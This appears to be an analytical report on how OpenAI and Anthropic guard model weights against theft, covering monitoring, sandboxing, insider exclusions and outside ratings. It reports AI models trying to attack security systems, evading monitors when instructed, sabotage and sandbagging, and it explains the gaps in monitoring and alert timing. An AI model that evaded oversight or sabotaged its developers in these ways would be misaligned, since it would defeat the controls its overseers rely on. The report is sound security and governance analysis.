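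Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and for tests when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools.

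OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported the pause as a requirement, which is slightly firmer than OpenAI's wording.

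OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Inference is the work of running a model, so for every 100 units of computing power used to run a monitored model, monitoring uses about 20 more. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, not to OpenAI's total computing power. The added computing power is still substantial, and OpenAI has given few other figures for the resources its security requires.

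The pauses gave OpenAI time to put these controls in place. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had resumed such training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Either that announcement covered other work, or OpenAI had paused again since August.

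OpenAI's tests gave it some reason for confidence in Astra itself. In simulated tests without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to.

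### Controls that protect the weights

Theft matters more for a Critical model than for earlier ones. OpenAI's main protections against misuse of Astra are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting abuse on its own servers and limiting who can use the advanced hacking features. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief with a copy of the weights could get around all three protections.

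A model with Critical cyber capability could also help someone steal weights. When OpenAI described the danger of such a model in 2025, it included its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

OpenAI published only a few words about how it protects the weights themselves. On August 7 it promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". In the system card, it described increased security for Astra's checkpoints, "using encryption and enhanced access controls". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often from partway through training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary published the same day, mentioned checkpoint encryption but not the access controls.

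Encryption makes stolen files useless to an outsider who reaches the storage without the key. But OpenAI had already written in May that it encrypted unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and it did not explain what was new in August. It might have started encrypting copies that the earlier policy missed, tightened control of the keys, or adopted the encrypted hardware it had proposed in 2024. These changes would give quite different levels of protection.

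"Enhanced access controls" is even vaguer. The phrase could mean that fewer people can open a checkpoint, that each request needs a second approver, that permissions expire sooner, or that fewer programs can read the files. OpenAI gave multi-party approval as an example of its access controls in May, but did not mention it in any of these passages on Astra.

OpenAI also wrote that it had reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. If a service for managing training jobs can always read every checkpoint, for example, anyone who hijacks the service, including a model, can read them too. If the service gets permission only while a particular job is running, a break-in at any other time gives an attacker much less. The same principle would limit employees, as with the expiring permissions that OpenAI described in 2024. OpenAI did not say whether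 it had cut the permissions of staff, software, or both.

### What the new controls would do about an employee

Several of these measures would make theft harder for an employee, even though OpenAI introduced them mainly for other reasons:

| Measure | Main threat it addresses | Effect on an employee who can already open the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | A model acting without authorization | Small, unless the employee's own jobs must run inside one |
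| Network isolation and offline training | A model acting without authorization; an outside thief | Closes some routes out, but not every place where staff can open weights |
| Fewer standing privileges | A model or outside thief using a hijacked account | Useful if the cuts apply to staff |
| Checkpoint encryption | An outside thief | Small, because the system decrypts files for authorized users |
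| Enhanced access controls | Not specified | Possibly large, depending on the details |
| Monitoring of model activity | A model acting without authorization | Small, unless the employee uses a model to carry out the theft |
| Training pauses | A model acting without authorization | None once work resumes |

Network isolation may be the most useful of these against insiders. An employee who hides code in a training job to send the weights elsewhere would face the same barriers as a model trying to escape. But researchers also work with weights outside training, and OpenAI has not described equivalent barriers for every system where they do so.

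The monitoring covers only what models do, so it would miss an employee who steals a checkpoint by copying it with an ordinary command. That generates no tokens for the detectors to inspect. OpenAI also wrote that it was improving its collection and monitoring of security logs, which would be more likely to catch such a theft, but it gave no alert target for them.

An employee who asked an AI coding agent to copy the files would be easier to catch, because the investigators check the agent's actions for data theft. But the employee could tell the agent to hide its actions, and OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The tests OpenAI described involved sabotage and deliberate underperformance, not weight theft.

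A ten-gigabit connection with no cap could carry a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, less than half the 30-minute alert target. So even if monitoring detected a theft, OpenAI would depend on its network controls to keep the weights from leaving before the alert. 日本時事新聞 reported that by November OpenAI could make research jobs stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But those 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and stopping a model's output is different from stopping a person's file transfer.

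OpenAI's account of the risks helps explain the gap. When it confirmed that Astra was Critical, OpenAI wrote that it needed to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious actors using the model, and the model taking unauthorized actions. Malicious actors could include employees, but the safeguards OpenAI described for that pathway were refusals, abuse detection and restrictions on users. It did not discuss theft of the weights, and its account had no clear counterpart to the 2025 phrase "either internal or external".

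The November overview followed the same pattern, with main sections on containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitored all internal model use involving tools, and had learned from the July incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

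Two days earlier, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI had announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on-site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. This gives outsiders a closer view than a published policy can, but the description doesn't commit them to checking who can open a checkpoint or whether opening one requires a second person's approval.

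## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and the attackers it leaves out

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, protects its model weights under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), groups of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by users, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and it described the security measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

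Under the policy at that time, a model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do either, but it couldn't rule out the weapons risk and chose to apply the standard early.

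ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales, despite the shared number. Unlike ASL-3, RAND's SL3 covers insiders who already have access to the weights.

### The goal and the four criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To show this, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

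- **Threat modeling.** Anthropic works out who might steal the weights and by what route, using established methods such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that real hackers have used. It also plans how to revise the analysis.
- **Security frameworks.** Anthropic follows industry standards and extends them where necessary. It expected this to include access controls, checks on software suppliers, monitoring and traps for intruders. It also expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or related work. RAND's 2024 report is on the list of guidance to follow "where appropriate".
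- **Audits.** Anthropic develops plans to audit the security program and share the findings with management. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat analysis, sampling to see whether controls work in practice, and attacks by leading outside testers.
- **Third-party environments.** Anthropic documents how its models meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's machines.

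These criteria are less strict than they appear. For example, Anthropic expected its protections to include encryption, but the criteria do not require every copy of the weights to be encrypted. The audit criterion calls for plans and for reports to management, neither of which the public would see. Like OpenAI, Anthropic judges its own compliance. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has met the standard. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

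The consequences of falling short were firmer. If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it had to find a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed too, it had to delete the weights. It also was not allowed to train models of equal or greater capability until the standard was in place.

### Which attackers the standard covers

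The attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop include hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and corporate espionage teams. They also include state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted methods, such as sending the same malicious email to ten thousand companies. The standard does not cover state-sponsored programs that target Anthropic with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build attacks from unpublished software flaws.

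Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do. A state weapons program already employs specialists, so it would gain little from a model that mainly helps beginners. This argument is reasonable for weapons, but a state could use a stolen model for other purposes, and its copy might leak to people who would benefit from the weapons advice.

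The list also includes "internal employees", but a footnote limits Anthropic's promise of "robust controls" to what the company calls basic insider risk, which comes from people without access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore leaves out sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time and are the employees best placed to steal the weights. These categories depend on access rather than skill, so a recruiter who is an expert hacker counts as a basic insider.

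### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic reported adding more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3 and described some of them. The most relevant to insiders is two-party control. For example, an engineer who needs to open a weight file to fix a fault logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person has to authorize the request. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker who had stolen the engineer's password would still need the key and would have to deceive another employee.

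Anybody who goes through this process is by definition a sophisticated insider, because they can request access. Two-party control therefore restrains the people Anthropic left out of the standard, since a thief acting alone would have to mislead a colleague first. The control does protect against them, but Anthropic has not promised that it is enough.

Anthropic left out the same details OpenAI did in June 2024, including how long a permission lasts, how many people hold one, who can approve it, and whether copying a file needs a second approval.

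The other controls mostly make it harder for outsiders to get in:

- Employees' computers use allowlisting, meaning they run only approved software. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside should fail to start. Anthropic claimed only that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".
- Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and engineers have to sign their changes cryptographically, so a thief can't easily slip in code under someone else's name. Claude helps to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.
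- Anthropic plants decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch, so that anyone who opens one gives themselves away.
- Partners that host Claude must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders and approval rules for access.

Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related roles, near the bottom of its expected range of 5 to 10 percent. According to a comment under Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Anthropic had put the figure at about 8 percent in May 2024 and expected it to grow. The two figures may be based on different definitions. Anthropic was also hiring quickly, so the security team may well have grown while shrinking as a share of the company.

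Anthropic acknowledged some weaknesses. Its list of future work starts with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some of these existed when the standard took effect. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and made suggestions that Anthropic called important but did not disclose. Anthropic wrote in the report that it believed its measures against misuse met the deployment standard. It did not write the same about its security measures, although activating the standard implies that it believed this.

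### How much time a bandwidth cap buys

Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as the most unusual and experimental of its new controls. It did not publish the size of its models or the rate limit it set, so the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte. Moving it out takes about 28 hours at a cap of 10 megabytes per second, or about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. If the thief compresses the weights to a tenth of their size, as RAND advised defenders to assume, these times fall to under 3 hours and about 28 hours.

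The cap only slows a theft, giving the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block it. Under the looser cap, a thief with a compressed copy could finish in an afternoon, possibly before anyone had looked into the first alert, while the tighter cap would give the team more than a day. The same cap could therefore protect well or hardly at all, depending on how fast the team reacts, and Anthropic gave no figure for that either.

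Anthropic called the controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights without detection, which implies that they weren't low enough in May 2025. It said the work had already helped it detect intrusions, because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems before they could set a limit.

### A promised list and a narrower scope

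The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, gave more specific measures for ASL-3. Staff would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and sensitive weights would be kept in centralized, restricted storage. Anthropic also promised to publish a fuller list of its measures after RAND's report came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic's list had still not appeared by October.

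That month Anthropic did publish 17 security measures that it planned for ASL-3, and they remain on its page of policy updates (2026). They included multi-party authorization for access to weights, research tools that work without direct access, and decoy files containing fake weights. Anthropic described the plans as "non-binding". The May 2025 report comes closest to the promised list but covers only some of the controls.

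Version 2.0 of the policy, also from October 2024, replaced the specific measures with the goal and criteria above. Stein-Perlman found the new standard too vague to be meaningful. Another commenter replied that it was much more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to withstand and how it would check. Stein-Perlman then changed his mind, reasoning that nobody yet knows which measures will work best and that committing to particular ones would waste resources.

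That is a fair defense of version 2.0, but it makes the list of attackers the most important part of the standard. Anthropic shortened that list on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. Previously, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without state involvement. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" that amended a footnote.

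| Someone trying to steal the weights | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A sales employee with no access to weight systems | In scope | In scope |
| A researcher who can request access and acts alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| A researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A criminal gang using a researcher's stolen login | In scope | In scope |

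Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they did not change the risk much. On automated research, it argued that the danger came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

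The argument about weapons has a gap, because the number of potential thieves matters less than what one of them could do with the weights. A single employee who put them online would give everyone a model without most of its safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch it the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument about research also seems incomplete, because a rival or a foreign government could steal a model able to do research and use it to speed up its own work.

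The table's last row is a further problem for the exclusion, because gangs often use stolen logins, and stopping them takes much the same controls as stopping the researcher. For this reason, a commenter later doubted on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organized cybercrime if the exclusion covered a large share of its technical staff. Two-party control protects against one stolen account, but less well against an attacker who holds two.

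Nothing published shows that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old wording. Anthropic disclosed and explained the change, and in the same month it wrote that it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", so it did not regard the problem as solved. But the timing is grounds for suspicion, because a company confident of meeting the old standard would have had little reason to narrow it a week before it applied.

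### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

In November 2025 Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have an interest in competing AI models. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. In his view, a competent team could then read the weights out of a machine's memory.

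Habryka thought this was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He objected because he thought Anthropic should follow its policy as written, and the class of attackers the policy named included some of the companies that owned the data centers.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that any of the companies had teams for stealing from partners.

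Their defense depends on treating executives at a cloud company as Anthropic's insiders. Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the wider reading, while he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought the wider reading was natural and would cover fewer outsiders than Anthropic employees.

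Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorized access to the weights, whereas the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". He did not know, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded it that way. Habryka took this as support, because if only authorized access counts, a cloud executive without it is not a sophisticated insider, and the promise about corporate espionage covers that executive after all.

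Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", which is an odd description of another company's executives. The standard also has a separate criterion for partners' environments, and Anthropic required partners to protect against their own insiders, which suggests that Anthropic saw those insiders as a threat to address.

Whether Anthropic actually broke its policy depends on how well the cloud companies' machines are protected from the companies themselves. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in it. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such hardware. He also took Anthropic's paper on the changes data centers would need to withstand physical attacks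 as a sign that they had not yet made those changes. Clinton could not discuss particular partners, so neither side could settle the question in public.

OpenAI has not faced the same charge, partly because it has never published a list of attackers precise enough to hold it to.

### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy and said the dispute had added to his doubts about including so much detail. Anthropic (2026) removed that detail in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, no longer sets out the ASL-3 Security Standard, its list of attackers or its definitions of insiders. Anthropic said it still uses the ASL labels for its current safeguards but had found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future ones.

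The larger change is in what Anthropic promises to do alone. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

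Anthropic's own plans still include ASL-3. The company promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It can replace individual measures as long as the resulting protections are at least as robust, but it did not explain how anyone would compare the old measures with the new ones.

The stronger protections have become recommendations. In version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, although Anthropic had not yet written that standard in detail. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends the same for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The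 recommended security still depends on the likely attackers, and developers would not have to defend against states bound by a credible international agreement on AI safety.

Anthropic does not claim to be at SL4 or promise to get there by any date. For the weapons threshold, its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. For automated research, it plans security research projects and closer monitoring inside the company. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, pointed out in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments in the old policy.

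The recommendations also call for stronger protection against insiders than ASL-3 did. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". It is concerned that staff could misuse internal tools or tamper with models, as well as steal them. Version 2.2 left out these malicious insiders, but they are now at the top of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry.

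### What binds Anthropic now

The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers legal duties, such as those in California's frontier AI law, in separate documents. Its main security commitment under the policy is to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it must account for them in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep the safeguard in line with that description or disclose any noteworthy change in later reports. This rule is useful because Anthropic would be breaking its policy if it described two-party control in a Risk Report and then quietly dropped it, although outsiders might not find out.

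Outside checks are limited. Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether the security works.

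Anthropic has also promised to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could match it at similar or lower cost. It would not necessarily delay a model to do so. In principle this promise could apply to security, but companies rarely publish enough about their security for a competitor to tell whether it is better.

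The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. In 2025, a spokesperson cited that process in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* to rebut the suggestion that the company could update the policy at any time. The process didn't prevent Anthropic from narrowing the rules a week before they first applied.

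In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was a binding promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Both points can be true, and they are a reason to read the current promise on ASL-3 as a statement of Anthropic's intentions, which it may revise.

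Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes the company's plans for better security, with goals that are public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic hopes and expects that its measures will keep it "highly protected against most attackers", the old ASL-3 wording, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. The goal closest to the insider problem is "eyes on everything". By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees and models. That could catch a researcher who misuses a valid permission.

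Anthropic has also tested much stricter isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the internet were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on physical security to match.

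Anthropic's broadest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. The list includes better physical security as the company builds its own data centers. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, it will reach its threshold for recommending SL4 some months before the deadline.

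## What outside analysts have concluded about OpenAI's security

Several outside analysts have graded AI developers' safety policies, and some of the grades cover security. The analysts worked from OpenAI's published documents, from questionnaires and from their own knowledge of the industry, and none inspected the company's systems.

Some outside analysts concluded that OpenAI's disclosure is vague, which anyone can check by reading the documents. Some concluded that its security is weak, which depends on computers and staff that outsiders can't see. Others concluded that the public evidence doesn't show whether its security is strong or weak. Judging the disclosure is different from judging the security, because a company can guard its weights well but describe its controls badly, or publish a detailed policy that its staff ignore.

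### Why a list of principles is hard to judge

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, reviewed the new framework in April 2025 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called it clearly better than the old one and did not object to the general direction of its security appendix, but he wrote that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these".

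Companies at quite different RAND levels could truthfully say they follow everything on OpenAI's list. One of its principles is least privilege, which a company can claim to follow whether it lets 30 researchers open the weights or 1,000, as long as it has decided that all of them need the access for their work. Multi-factor authentication is no more informative, since banks and small startups both use it.

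Stein-Perlman thought stronger principles were possible, such as making it very hard even for staff to download the weights. Outsiders could imagine testing this one by giving a hired tester a researcher's login and seeing how far they get.

He thought the lack of accountability mattered more. OpenAI had promised outside audits and public summaries of their findings, but he expected these to give the public little view of the company's security. He wanted OpenAI to publish:

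- the results of penetration tests, or at least a statement that skilled testers had tried a particular attack and failed
- the attackers it planned to withstand and those it did not, as Anthropic had done
- its security incidents and its track record
- a goal of being able to reach SL5, with a plan for getting there

He pointed out that the public learned of two OpenAI security incidents only after a delay, and he suspected there might be others. In one, someone stole internal messages in early 2023. The other led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, to raise concerns with the board. Neither is evidence that anyone has taken model weights, but both are reasons not to treat OpenAI's silence as strong evidence that no one has.

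Stein-Perlman also doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises. In the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI committed to have independent auditors check its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and he wrote that the company ignored this commitment. In a later post on his site, AI Lab Watch, he called OpenAI's promise to summarize audit findings "fuzzy" and doubted it for the same reason.

This is a strong argument that OpenAI's disclosure is vague and its security therefore unknown, but not yet an argument that its security is weak.

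### Marks for the published policies

The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent on a criterion if it had not mentioned the subject and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". SaferAI had published an earlier round of ratings, also with 65 criteria, in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

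Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, not blog posts or system cards, so OpenAI got no credit for its June 2024 account of how researchers request access, and Anthropic got none for its report on activating ASL-3.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a wider scope. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The Institute took its safety framework criteria from SaferAI but let the experts decide how much weight to give each one. It gave them public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and the answers to a 35-question survey that both OpenAI and Anthropic completed. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025.

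Stein-Perlman also keeps a scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), and its July 2025 version has a category for preparation for extreme security. To do well in it, a company has to be preparing to protect its weights and code even from OC5, the strongest class of attacker RAND defines, by the time AI massively speeds up research.

| Who gave the mark | What it covers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
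| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The whole framework | 33% | 34% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Security measures against theft of a model | 40% | 40% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Outside checks that those measures are enough | 25% | 25% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | The whole framework | C+ | C+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | The whole framework | C+ | B- |
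| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Preparation for extreme security | 0% | 3% |

The two companies' scores are close on almost every line, although Anthropic has never scored lower than OpenAI. Both did well compared with the rest of the industry. The median framework in the SaferAI study scored 18 percent overall, and only OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 10 percent for outside checks on their security measures.

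OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 40 percent, but for different reasons. OpenAI described its security measures for High models in some detail but had none for Critical ones. Anthropic described its measures for ASL-2, a lower level, and gave only broad outcomes for ASL-3. Amazon scored highest, at 74 percent, largely because it gave nearly three pages of specifics, including the encryption standards it uses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company with strong practices and sparse documents could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They said they had checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were good.

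Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10 percent on the question of how much security is enough, their lowest mark on that criterion, because it declined to state what level of protection would be sufficient. Google DeepMind got 75 percent for tying each capability threshold to a RAND security level. G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped to write its framework, got 90 percent for stating that, at one of its levels, even a state-sponsored attacker should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. OpenAI's score is the best numerical evidence that its disclosure is vague, but it doesn't measure whether the company's controls work.

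The ratings also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its current ones may differ.

### What the Future of Life Institute could not grade

The Future of Life Institute's letter grades are even less informative about how well companies protect model weights. The Institute wrote that it "cannot assess" practices such as investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful. Its survey covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and general safety practices, but had no section on security.

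The experts' comments on OpenAI's framework mostly concerned governance. They objected to the leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group and to the clause about competitors. They credited Google DeepMind for using RAND's levels but gave its framework a C, below OpenAI's grade. The grades are therefore doubtful as a ranking of the two companies' security.

The grading sheets also list the April 2025 Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's policy but omit the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six days before the evidence deadline. For Anthropic, they list both the main policy and the equivalent document for regulators. The experts may therefore have graded OpenAI without its most recent description of how it protects model weights. They graded it before the Hugging Face incident and the controls that followed.

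AI Lab Watch's zero could easily mislead too. It is a score for preparing to withstand the most capable attackers in RAND's scheme, and none of the seven companies on the scorecard got more than 5 percent. Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed his words more than his numbers, which he described as largely judgment calls.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* but did not score them. The policies included OpenAI's from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May 2025, and 11 of the 12 had provisions on securing model weights. OpenAI's promise to protect its weights therefore does little to set it apart from other developers with such policies.

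### The point OpenAI won at Stanford

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, gave the most favorable verdict. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave OpenAI the full mark, 1 out of 1, for disclosing how it prevents theft of its models. OpenAI earned only one point on the first 20 indicators, which are mainly about training data, so the scorers were not generally lenient.

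A developer could earn this mark, though, by disclosing specific steps to safeguard its weights or by disclosing that it took none, so a company that admitted to having no protection would have received the same mark as OpenAI.

The evidence behind the mark was also weaker than it could have been. The recorded answer is a single sentence, written in OpenAI's voice, that refers readers to the company's May 2024 post on secure infrastructure. That post mostly described future plans, though OpenAI's June 2024 post on its existing controls would probably have earned the point anyway. Still, the mark shows only that OpenAI has disclosed something, which its critics can accept without changing their view.

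### Estimates of a RAND level

Two analysts have gone further and placed OpenAI on RAND's scale by name. Neither had inside evidence that they could cite.

Stein-Perlman has applied RAND's security levels to OpenAI twice, each time to something different. On AI Lab Watch, he assessed OpenAI's written standard for High models, writing that its themes "sound to me like SL2 or slightly better". He meant that a company doing what the standard describes would end up around SL2, but he added that the wording was too vague for anyone to tell whether a company was meeting it.

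Later in 2025, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he guessed that OpenAI's actual security was "slightly above SL2". In the same passage, he complained that OpenAI had published nothing substantive about its security and had not named the attackers it thought it could stop.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies' safety case therefore depended on keeping the weights away from extremists, including any who might get them from a criminal gang. Stein-Perlman thought these models required SL3 security, and he guessed that OpenAI fell short of it.

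He judged the other three companies by the same test:

- Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against organized criminals would be adequate if true, but he was doubtful because of its exclusion for insiders.
- Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 was fully credible, but SL2 seemed to him too low.
- xAI's claim to be able to stop a motivated attacker without state backing was very implausible.

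In the same post, he credited OpenAI, and Anthropic even more, with decent evidence that their misuse filters were fairly robust. He had no such evidence about security, so he guessed.

The other estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop over the following years. Dean judged that "leading AI companies in the US like OpenAI and Anthropic" were at level 2 for the security of their weights in December 2024. His argument was about such companies in general, and he gave no evidence specific to either one.

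He assumed that about 1,000 employees at these companies worked with model weights in their daily research. Since level 3 covers insiders, he reasoned that a company that can't reliably stop its own researchers from taking the weights can't have reached it, however well it protects the weights from outsiders. He thought Google, an older company with more established security, might already be at level 3.

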